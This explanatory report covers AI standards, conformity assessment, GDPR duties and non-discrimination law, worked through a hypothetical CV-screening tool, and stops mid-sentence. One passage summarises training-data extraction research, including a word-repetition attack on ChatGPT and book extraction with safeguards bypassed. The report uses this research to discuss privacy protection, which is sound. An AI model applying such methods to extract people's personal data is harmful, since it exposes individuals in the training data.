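# Technical standards for AI systems and how they are used to show that risks are managed

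## What standards are and what it means to show adherence to them

A technical standard is a document, agreed in a standards body, that sets requirements, methods or vocabulary for a product or activity. For example, standards set the proportions of A4 paper and how food factories clean their machines. Standards are voluntary unless a law requires them. In recent years, standards bodies have begun to write standards for artificial intelligence. Organisations that build or use AI cite these, along with laws and government frameworks, when a regulator, customer or court wants to know whether the organisation has the risks under control.

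All of these are external benchmarks: requirements that someone outside the organisation has set, and against which others can judge its conduct or its product. (Machine-learning researchers also call a test dataset a benchmark, which is a different thing.)

### Risk, and the cycle for managing it

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, online edition) gives nearly the same definition. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The probability of harm depends on how many people are exposed to the hazard, how often it leads to an actual event, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm.

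A hypothetical retail chain gets 20,000 job applications a year and buys a CV-screening tool from a software company. The tool, version A, is a classifier, a program trained on the chain's past hiring decisions. It reads fixed items from each CV (years of experience, qualifications, previous posts) and returns a score from 0 to 100. Recruiters see only the applicants who score 70 or more. The software company is the provider, the party that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the chain is the deployer, the party that uses it. One hazard is that the tool marks down people with a gap in their employment, and the resulting harm is that a qualified applicant loses the chance of an interview.

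Managing that risk is a cycle. The provider identifies hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as recruiters never looking below the cut-off. It then estimates the risk. For example, it might run old applications through the tool and find that the tool turns away 18% of qualified people with a career gap and 9% of those without one. Next, it evaluates the risk by deciding whether a risk of that size is tolerable. If the risk is too large, the provider controls it by changing the design and, where that is not enough, by adding safeguards or by informing and training the recruiters. The risk that remains after these controls is the residual risk. The provider then monitors the tool in use, since next year's applicants will differ from last year's, and repeats the cycle. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run much the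 same cycle for as long as the system is in use.

ISO and IEC had physical products in mind when they defined harm, so their definition covers injury to health and damage to property or the environment, but not the loss of a job interview. The AI Act adds harm to fundamental rights, which includes discrimination by a hiring tool. But a scheme designed for physical products has no obvious unit for measuring discrimination.

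The evaluation step is weaker still, because Article 9 does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO and IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", whereas Article 9 requires residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable". In practice, the provider writes the risk acceptability criteria, the rules for deciding which remaining risks are low enough to accept.

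### Laws, standards, frameworks and codes

The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains that, under World Trade Organization rules, technical regulations are mandatory measures that governments impose, while standards are voluntary. A voluntary framework is looser than a standard and consists of recommended practices that an organisation, often a government agency, publishes under its own name. The best-known one for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US agency NIST. A code of practice gives practical guidance on how to behave in a field where legal duties usually already exist.

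A code of practice can have legal consequences even where its rules are voluntary. In the UK government's *The Highway Code*, the "MUST" rules restate the law, so a driver who breaks one commits an offence. Ignoring a "should" rule is not an offence in itself, but the introduction warns that courts may use the lapse as evidence of liability.

The legal weight of these documents varies even within a single regime. The European Commission has endorsed a code of practice for general-purpose AI models and describes it as a practical tool similar to the European standards written for the AI Act. But only the standards can bring a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must prove that a company following them has not met the law. Some documents from standards bodies contain no requirements at all. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*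 summarises one European draft that is purely informative, so a company's claim to follow that draft shows very little.

Standards also differ in what they fix. A vocabulary standard fixes what a term means, so that "A4" is the same sheet in Lagos and in Lyon. A measurement standard fixes the method or the reference point: a shop's scales show a true kilogram because somebody checked them against a known weight. A process standard fixes what an organisation must do and document, without fixing the result. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* gives the example of factory practices that keep supermarket food safe to eat. A performance standard fixes a result that the product must reach, such as the accuracy a medical device needs before hospitals may rely on it. (Interface standards, which make a plug fit a socket, matter less for showing that risks are under control.)

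Process and performance standards are the easiest of these to confuse, and the difference matters because following a process doesn't guarantee a good result. A factory can follow its cleaning procedure exactly and still ship a bad batch. Many process standards describe a management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to run and correct an activity. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists management-system standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, as one of four practical categories of AI standard.

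The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) applies these types of standard to a bias audit, which checks whether a system's inputs or outputs are unfairly skewed. Vocabulary standards define "bias" and "fairness", measurement standards supply the metric, and process standards cover how the organisation runs its development. A performance standard would set how much bias, if any, is acceptable. For performance standards, the guide lists the same two documents on bias that it lists for measurement. The list is only indicative, but it suggests that in early 2024 the government had no standard to cite that set an actual limit.

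### Who writes them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies, which send experts to technical committees and vote on the drafts. They write many AI standards jointly, which is why those standards carry the prefix "ISO/IEC". ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, places the IEEE alongside them. The IEEE is an association of engineers whose standards come from practitioners.

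CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which drafts standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft the standards. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation on the committee's work, participants come from more than 20 countries and represent large and small businesses, researchers, consumers and campaigning organisations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by contrast, is an agency of the US Department of Commerce.

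An AI company may well have an employee on the committee that writes the standards it is assessed against. A standard is external only in the sense that no single company controls the text. To find out how demanding it is, a reader has to look at its requirements.

### Five links from a rule to a result

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard for the field, allows those requirements to be detailed or general, and most requirements for AI are general. It takes five steps to get from a general requirement to a result that anyone can rely on.

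| Link | Meaning | Version A of the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What a law, standard or contract demands | The tool must not turn away qualified applicants without good reason |
| Criterion | The precise test for deciding whether the requirement holds | Of the applicants whom two recruiters separately rate as qualified, at least 90% score 70 or more |
| Evidence | The records and measurements that bear on the criterion | Scores for 2,000 past applications, with an account of how the testers chose them |
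| Assessor | Whoever compares the evidence with the criterion | The software company, the retail chain or an outside body |
| Consequence | What follows in law or in business | The chain signs the contract, or a court gives the result some weight |

Evidence can come from testing, inspection or audit. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page compares testing to a laboratory's analysis of a blood sample and inspection to the regular check of a fire extinguisher. In an audit, auditors gather information about something, often a management system, and judge how far it meets requirements the parties set beforehand.

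When an organisation sets its own target, meeting it proves little, because the organisation chooses the measure, the threshold and the test cases, and could choose them all after seeing the results. Suppose a software company promises that its recruitment tool will agree with human recruiters at least 90% of the time. It tests the tool on 1,000 past applications and reports 92% agreement. If the recruiters shortlisted only 80 of those applicants, a program that rejected everyone would also score 92%, because it would agree with the recruiters about the other 920.

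Fixing the target in advance solves part of this problem. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, providers must test against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand, so they cannot loosen them after seeing the results. They can still choose lenient ones at the start. A self-set target has some use, because customers can hold the company to it once it is public, and it may be stricter than any outside rule. But as the UK government's guide puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". An outsider cannot tell whether a target is strict or lax without something external to compare it with.

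### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

When the software company assesses its own tool, ISO/IEC call this first-party assessment, even if the company hires a consultant who works under its control. Second-party assessment is done by a customer, as when the retail chain tests the tool on its own applicants before buying. ISO/IEC also include regulators and consumer groups in this category because they represent the people who use a product. Third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. Independent here means free from the provider's control or authority. The provider can still pay for the assessment, and a certification body normally counts the firm it certifies as its client.

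A provider's own statement that it meets the requirements is called a declaration. Written confirmation from an independent body is called certification. Accreditation is an accreditation body's confirmation that a certifier is competent and impartial. ISO does not certify anyone, and it points out that accreditation is not compulsory, so a buyer has to check separately whether a certifier is accredited. Certifiers of AI management systems have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which was published in 2025 and appears in OIML's *International Standards on AI*.

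An independent report published by the UK government compares showing adherence to a standard with auditing financial accounts, which people trust because an outside accountancy firm has checked them. The comparison has limits. A certificate covers only a stated scope, so readers have to check whether it applies to the product, the company's procedures or one department. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the requirements are no longer met. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement of conformity gives assurance but is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee, so any legal effect has to come from a law or a contract.

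The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists high risks from non-compliance as one reason for third-party testing. The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, but *Article 43* (European Commission edition), as first adopted, has their providers do the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. The EU has since amended the article. The Commission can bring in outside assessors later if self-assessment works badly.

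### The same tool on a language model

Some years later, the retail chain replaces version A with version B, an assistant that its own staff built. Version B runs on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Here, it is a large language model that the chain rents from an AI company. When a recruiter types a request for the five best candidates for the Leeds store, the assistant reads the CVs, writes a paragraph on each person, and recommends five. It also drafts rejection emails to the others and can send them. Version A is a scoring system, which outputs a number on a fixed scale, while version B is a generative system, which outputs open-ended content or actions.

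The 90% criterion in the table suits version A without changes. Version B has no score or cut-off, and its answer can change with the wording of the request, the order of the CVs, or the AI company's next update. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) measured how order affected the evaluations of four language models. When the models compared two CVs, all four chose the stronger one significantly more often if it came second, although the qualifications were identical in both orders.

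Older screening technology can be more consistent than language models. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports how often a screening decision flips when someone rewords a CV without changing the competence it describes. The rates for two simple keyword-matching scorers were 4.0% and 5.2%, much lower than for the language models tested, which were small and mostly from 2024. The paper rightly warns against concluding that keyword matching screens better. A program that gives every applicant 50 points is perfectly consistent, but it can't identify the better candidates. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that language models do not always choose the more qualified candidate, especially when two CVs are similar, and that larger and newer models do better. Version B may well read CVs more intelligently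 than version A, but it lacks a fixed behaviour that one round of testing could establish.

Its legal position is also less settled. Annex III of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's *Employment* guidance includes a worked example of a ranking tool very like version A, which counts as high-risk even though recruiters can override it. A system that only organises the information in CVs into a searchable database is not subject to the high-risk duties. Version B can do either job, depending on what the recruiter types, so its classification depends on the intended purpose that the provider states in its instructions and marketing. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Commission's draft guidelines as creating a presumption that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems have high-risk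 purposes, unless the provider has clearly excluded those purposes throughout its documents.

According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs can also become a provider, and keeping a human in the loop does not change the classification. The retail chain could ask the software company for its test results with version A, but with version B it may have to produce that evidence itself, about a model that another company trained and can alter.

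## Data protection law as a benchmark

A CV consists almost entirely of personal data, so both versions of the screening tool fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied in the EU since May 2018, which makes it older than any of the AI standards, and it covers nearly any use of information about an identifiable living person. Unlike a technical standard, it is binding, and authorities can fine a company that breaches its main principles up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

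The GDPR contains few measurable limits. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there, regards this as a strength. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the GDPR as principled legislation that lets organisations devise their own processes, as long as they adhere to the basic principles.

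The GDPR assigns most duties to the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. With version A, the retail chain is the controller of its applicants' data, and the software company is the processor if it hosts the tool. If the software company also uses the applications to improve its product, it becomes a controller for that purpose.

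### The principles, and who has to prove them

Article 5 sets out six principles and then makes the controller responsible for demonstrating that it follows them.

| Principle | What it demands | What the chain might show for version A |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | A legal ground for each use, no deception, clear information | A notice telling applicants that software scores their CVs |
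| Purpose limitation | No reuse for an incompatible purpose | A rule against using applications for marketing |
| Data minimisation | No more data than the purpose needs | A reason for each item the tool reads |
| Accuracy | Correct facts, kept up to date where necessary | A way to correct a misread qualification |
| Storage limitation | Deletion or anonymisation once the purpose has ended | A deletion date for unsuccessful applications |
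| Integrity and confidentiality | Protection against leaks and loss | Access controls and security tests |
| Accountability | Proof of all the above | The records behind the other six rows |

The GDPR works as a benchmark because its accountability principle requires organisations to show that they comply. If the regulator asks why an organisation's AI tool reads employment dates, the organisation must be able to explain, and a missing record can itself be a breach.

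Accuracy has a narrower meaning in data protection law than in machine learning. The data are inaccurate if version A records a degree that an applicant never took. Giving a good candidate a score of 64 is a poor prediction, which is more naturally a problem of fairness.

Article 25 extends the principles to design. The controller must build in safeguards both when choosing a system and while running it, and by default the system must use only the data needed for each purpose. The controller must also consider the state of the art, the cost and the risk. So the chain can't simply copy a list of approved measures, and a measure that was adequate in 2020 may not be adequate now.

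### When software makes the decision

Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

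In version A, recruiters never see applicants who score below 70, so the software alone decides to reject them. The article can still apply when the software passes a score to a human. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. It would be safest for the chain to have recruiters read the CVs below the cut-off and to give them the time and authority to overrule the score.

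Version B is harder to classify, because it recommends five people and leaves the choice to the recruiter. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, reads "decision" broadly. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) do not rule out that showing a user particular content through a recommender system could count as a decision, notably when the consequences are serious. A shortlist that recruiters habitually accept looks closer to a decision than a social media feed does.

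### Version A goes through an impact assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Version A fits one of the cases the article lists, which is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them.

The chain first describes the processing: what the tool reads, which applicants it hides from recruiters, who can see the scores, how long the chain keeps them and what the software company does with the data.

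The next step in the chain is to assess necessity and proportionality by asking whether a less intrusive method would work. The tool reads the exact dates of each job, which reveal career gaps. The total number of years in relevant work would serve the purpose with less data.

The third step is to assess the risks to applicants. If 2,000 qualified applicants a year have a career gap, the tool rejects 360 of them at the 18% rate found in the earlier test. At the 9% rate for people without a gap, it would reject 180.

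The chain then chooses its measures, replacing the dates with total years of experience and having recruiters read every CV that scores between 60 and 69. Suppose a second test on old applications gives a rejection rate of 11% for people with a gap. That is 220 people a year, still 40 more than at the lower rate.

If the chain has a data protection officer, it must seek that officer's advice, and where appropriate it should ask applicants or their representatives for their views. If the residual risk is high, Article 36 requires the chain to consult the regulator before it starts. But the GDPR does not specify whether 40 extra rejections a year is a high risk. The chain makes that judgement itself, and usually no outsider reads the assessment unless someone complains or the regulator investigates. An impact assessment therefore resembles a process standard in that the chain has to work out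 the figure of 40 and defend it.

### Certificates under the GDPR, and ISO/IEC 27701

Under Article 42, an accredited body or a regulator can certify for up to three years that a particular processing operation meets approved criteria. The certificate can help a controller show compliance, and regulators take it into account when they set fines. It does not reduce the controller's responsibility or create a presumption of conformity. Europrivacy is one such certification scheme, and the EDPB adopted further opinions on it in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

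ISO/IEC 27701 is a management-system standard for privacy, with controls for both data controllers and processors. The 2019 edition extended the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, while the 2025 edition can be used without it. An annex maps the standard's clauses to articles of the GDPR.

That mapping helps an organisation find gaps, but an ISO/IEC 27701 certificate is not an Article 42 certificate. The ISO/IEC audit assesses how an organisation manages privacy, whereas Article 42 certification covers specific processing operations. The software company could hold a valid ISO/IEC 27701 certificate while version A still rejected people without human review.

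### Does a language model contain personal data?

With version A, the chain can find almost all the personal data in its database. The classifier might consist of 40 weights, fitted to tens of thousands of past applications. The large language model in version B has billions of weights, and its developer trained it on text that mentions vast numbers of people. If those weights contain personal data, the GDPR's duties apply to the model as well as to the CVs that recruiters enter into it.

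Regulators disagreed about whether large language models store personal data. In July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that they do not, because their weights represent statistical relations between fragments of text. Two months later, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB for a common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that a model designed to supply personal data about people in its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous, and that whether other models are anonymous depends on the case.

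The test has two parts. Using means that are reasonably likely, the chance of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data. An authority works through the test roughly as follows:

1. It asks whether anyone can single out a person, link records about a person or infer information about a person. These criteria come from a 2014 opinion on anonymisation. The EDPB expects AI models to need a thorough evaluation here.
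2. It considers which means of identification are realistic, given the training data, the way the developer released the model, other available information, the cost and time, and current technology.
3. It considers who might try. A model open to the public faces more kinds of attack than one that only employees can reach.
4. It examines the design: which sources the developer chose or excluded, how it filtered the data, whether its training method limits memorisation, and what restrains the outputs.
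5. It reviews audits and tests against known attacks, including membership inference (working out whether a person's data were in the training set) and regurgitation (outputs that repeat training data).
6. It checks the documentation, including who tested the model, how and with what results.

If the authority cannot confirm from this material that the measures were effective, it can conclude that the developer has breached its accountability obligations. The opinion also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. It sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

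### What extraction experiments have found

The EDPB cites several experiments to support its caution. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and ranked them by signs of memorisation. They checked 1,800 of the samples and confirmed that 604 matched the training data. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details.

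Nasr and colleagues attacked ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) by telling it to repeat one word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced long passages of other text, which they compared with a large collection of web pages. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. ChatGPT had seemed far less prone to memorisation under ordinary prompts, which supports the warning about tests against known attacks.

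Later models can still reproduce long texts. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues asked four commercial models to continue the opening of a book and then kept asking for more. Without bypassing safeguards, they recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. With safeguards bypassed, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4% from GPT-4.1.

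A famous novel appears on the web many times, while an ordinary person's CV may appear once or not at all, so these percentages are a poor guide to the risk to one job applicant. But the EDPB's test covers anyone in the training data, so a few confirmed contact details are enough to defeat a claim that the whole model is anonymous.

A job applicant could hardly prove alone that a model was trained on their data. Zhang and colleagues, whom the EDPB also cites, argued in 2024 that membership inference attacks cannot prove this. A researcher would need to know how often the attack gives a false alarm, which would require a comparable model trained without the data. It therefore matters that the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the developer.

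The test for whether data are anonymous may soon change. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July 2026, would replace the 2014 opinion on which the first step above relies. The draft says that the same data may be anonymous for one entity but not for another. The AI company might therefore hold personal data in its weights while the retail chain, which never sees the weights, does not. The chain would still be responsible for the CVs and for whatever the assistant writes about applicants.

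### Differential privacy and the missing number

One technique that the EDPB names, differential privacy, does come with a number. It limits how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D' be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

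Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D') in S] + δ

Including a person's data can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times what it would otherwise be, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee.

For ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. Suppose a model trained without an applicant's CV has a 1 in 10,000 chance of printing a certain phone number. Ignoring δ, training on the CV could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 10,000. For ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981, and the same chance could rise to nearly 30%. These are upper limits, and the real effect may be far smaller, but at ε = 8 the mathematical guarantee alone is weak.

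The allowance δ also needs to be chosen carefully. A procedure that published each applicant's CV with probability 1 in 20,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00005. With 20,000 applicants, it would still expose one CV on average.

The protection that a stated ε offers depends on what it covers. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters trained with ε of at most 2. Google found no detectable memorisation in its tests, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), not each person. If someone's details appear in four sequences, the values add up to ε = 8, which again gives a factor of 2,981.

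Neither the GDPR nor Opinion 28/2024 sets a value for ε. NIST's 2025 guidelines for evaluating differential privacy leave the choice to the organisation. The US Census Bureau chose a total ε of 19.61 for the data that states used to redraw electoral districts after the 2020 census. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise differential privacy with an ε so large that it guaranteed almost no privacy. A buyer needs to ask for ε, δ and the unit of data the guarantee covers.

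### Erasure and invented facts

Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, for example when the controller no longer needs their data or used it unlawfully. If a rejected applicant asks the chain to delete their CV, the chain can remove it from the database. With version A, it can also retrain the small classifier overnight, and with version B, it can also delete the logs of what recruiters typed. But if the AI company has trained its model on the CV, no entry in the weights corresponds to that applicant, because training adjusts many weights at once and each weight reflects many documents.

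Retraining without the CV would remove its influence, but a developer could not afford to retrain a large model for every request. Unlearning methods adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Output filters block the data but leave the weights unchanged. The EDPB accepts both kinds of measure as possible safeguards, but describes post-training techniques as ones that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", which is less than erasure. It also says authorities can order a company to erase the whole training dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate.

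Accuracy is harder still, because a language model can produce a false statement that isn't in its training data. Suppose a CV says that an applicant left a job in 2021, and the assistant writes that her employer dismissed her. The EDPB treats inaccurate information that a model infers as potentially personal data, so a company can't avoid the accuracy principle by pointing out that the model invented the statement. But the company has no stored record to correct, and the error may return when a recruiter words the request differently.

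The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft, recommend that developers collect data from reliable sources, timestamp it and validate it before training. Better training data solves only part of the problem, because a model trained only on true statements could still combine them into a false one.

The chain has better options at the point of use. It can make the assistant quote the line of the CV that supports each claim, and have recruiters check the quotations. It can also sample summaries to measure the errors that remain. If 6 of 500 summaries contain an unsupported claim, the error rate is 1.2%, which would affect about 240 people in a year with 20,000 applications. The accuracy principle requires the chain to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, but it doesn't give an acceptable error rate, so the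 chain again has to set and defend its own.

### Whose breach is it?

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, that may affect whether the companies that build on it can use it lawfully. Many developers rely on legitimate interest as their legal ground for training, which does not require consent. Under the EDPB's three-step test, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real; the processing must be necessary for it; and people's rights must not override it. The last step depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect the processing, and mentioning training in a privacy policy is not enough on its own to show that they could.

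The opinion distinguishes three cases in which a developer trained a model unlawfully. If the same developer uses the model, an authority decides case by case how far the breach affects that use. If another organisation deploys the model and it still contains personal data, the authority considers whether that organisation appropriately checked how the model was developed. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the breach should not affect the model's later operation.

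The retail chain is in the second position with version B. It should ask where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach, and it should check more thoroughly because hiring decisions carry serious risks. It will depend heavily on the AI company's answers, because few retailers could test a rented model against extraction attacks and none could inspect its weights.

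### Chatbots before regulators and courts

Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted first. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces its investigation to press reports about a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. The Garante temporarily banned the service ten days later. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations. The Polish case began with a complaint from a security researcher, Lukasz Olejnik, about invented biographical details. In April 2024 the campaign group noyb filed a complaint in Austria about accuracy.

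In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that the company had not shown that it identified a legal ground before training its models, and that its privacy information was inadequate. Chiara (2025) also lists accuracy among the breaches, but the court's later summary of the charges omits it.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed by then. The court disagreed, because a pending case must move to the lead authority if no final decision has been made. The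 court did not examine the alleged breaches (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026).

So the ruling neither clears OpenAI nor shows how the principles apply to a language model. Immediately after the ruling, the Garante could still appeal, and according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had issued a final decision about the period of ChatGPT's launch.

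Regulators have achieved more by negotiation. In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause training on Europeans' public posts after talks with the Irish regulator. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on outputs. That month, a higher regional court in Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request for an injunction against the training. In 2024, X stopped using European users' posts to train its chatbot Grok after the Irish regulator took the company to the High Court.

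The latest intervention, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, concerns agents that can read people's messages. The regulator says that training models on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies that had planned to do so have now committed not to. The regulator is also concerned about people who write to someone with such an agent without knowing that it reads their messages. If the chain connected version B to its recruiters' mailboxes, applicants and their referees would be in that position.

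Formal penalties take a long time to collect. The Irish regulator has imposed fines totalling about €4.5 billion, but companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable.

### Flexible enough, or impossible to meet?

The case for flexibility is that the GDPR's principles have given regulators grounds to demand opt-outs, notices and filters, even though the law was not written with chatbots in mind. A fixed technical limit from 2018 would probably be useless by now. The Data Protection Commission also runs a voluntary scheme in which companies discuss products with it before launch.

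Others object that some of the duties cannot be met. A developer cannot find every person mentioned in billions of web pages, delete one person's influence on demand or guarantee that a model's output will never contain made-up facts. The EDPB concedes that complying with certain requirements "can be challenging" when developers scrape the web. Some in the industry therefore want the law to change, while noyb argued in its 2024 complaint that a system that cannot produce accurate results about people should not generate data about them.

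The disagreement is about how far the law requires a result and how far it requires only an effort. For accuracy, the law requires "every reasonable step", so a careful company can comply even if its system sometimes errs. Article 17 has no general exception for erasure that is too costly or difficult, so developers have a strong reason to argue that their weights contain no personal data. The flexible view is mostly right for the retail chain, which can write the notices, delete the CVs, check the summaries and keep a human in charge. The impossibility argument is strong against the developer of the underlying model, whose compliance problems the chain cannot fix.

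EU lawmakers are considering amendments to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* quotes an industry association that wanted "bolder action" and noyb's Max Schrems, who called the proposal a gift to large US technology companies.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their text would let companies rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate AI (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many developers already do this, but its legality has been disputed. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states also want to allow sensitive data in AI training under new safeguards. They rejected the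 Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which might have taken some models outside the law. noyb's *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) condemns the text as a massive loophole for AI.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions must then negotiate a common text. A clearer legal ground for training would help developers with the lawfulness principle, but it would not establish how to erase one person's data from a trained model or how many invented claims about job applicants are too many.

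## Non-discrimination law as a benchmark

The GDPR leaves the retail chain to set its own limits, but non-discrimination law comes closer to supplying one. In 1978, US agencies adopted a simple ratio for deciding which hiring procedures need a closer look, and New York City now makes employers publish a similar ratio for hiring software. The federal government has begun to abandon its ratio, but applicants can still sue over the disparities it measures. The chain can calculate the ratio easily for version A but not for version B.

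### Intentional discrimination and disparate impact

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Intentional discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating people worse because of one of these characteristics. The chain would do this if it set version A to subtract ten points from every woman's score.

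Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice burdens one group more than another and the employer cannot justify it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required applicants to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

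A disparate-impact claim has three steps, as the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes a smaller disparity.

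After its impact assessment, the chain made changes such as stopping the tool from reading employment dates. These changes lowered the rejection rate for qualified people with a career gap. If most of those people are women, a woman whom the original tool rejected could cite the changes as the alternative in the last step.

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability. The victim does not have to prove intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. British law, which would govern the Leeds store, uses the same two categories.

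The EU directives contain no numerical threshold for indirect discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British employment rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women satisfied, so the women's rate was 0.89 times the men's. The Court thought this gap did not, on its face, show indirect discrimination. But a smaller gap could, it added, if it persisted over a long period, so no fixed ratio guarantees that a European employer is safe.

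### The four-fifths rule on version A

The US ratio comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, adopted the Guidelines jointly with other agencies. The ratio is each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Agencies generally regard a result below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact.

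Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs at the chain's first American store, and 60 men and 40 women score 70 or more. The impact ratio is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. With ten applicants of each sex, 6 men and 4 women would give the same ratio, but that difference could easily be chance. A common test for this divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

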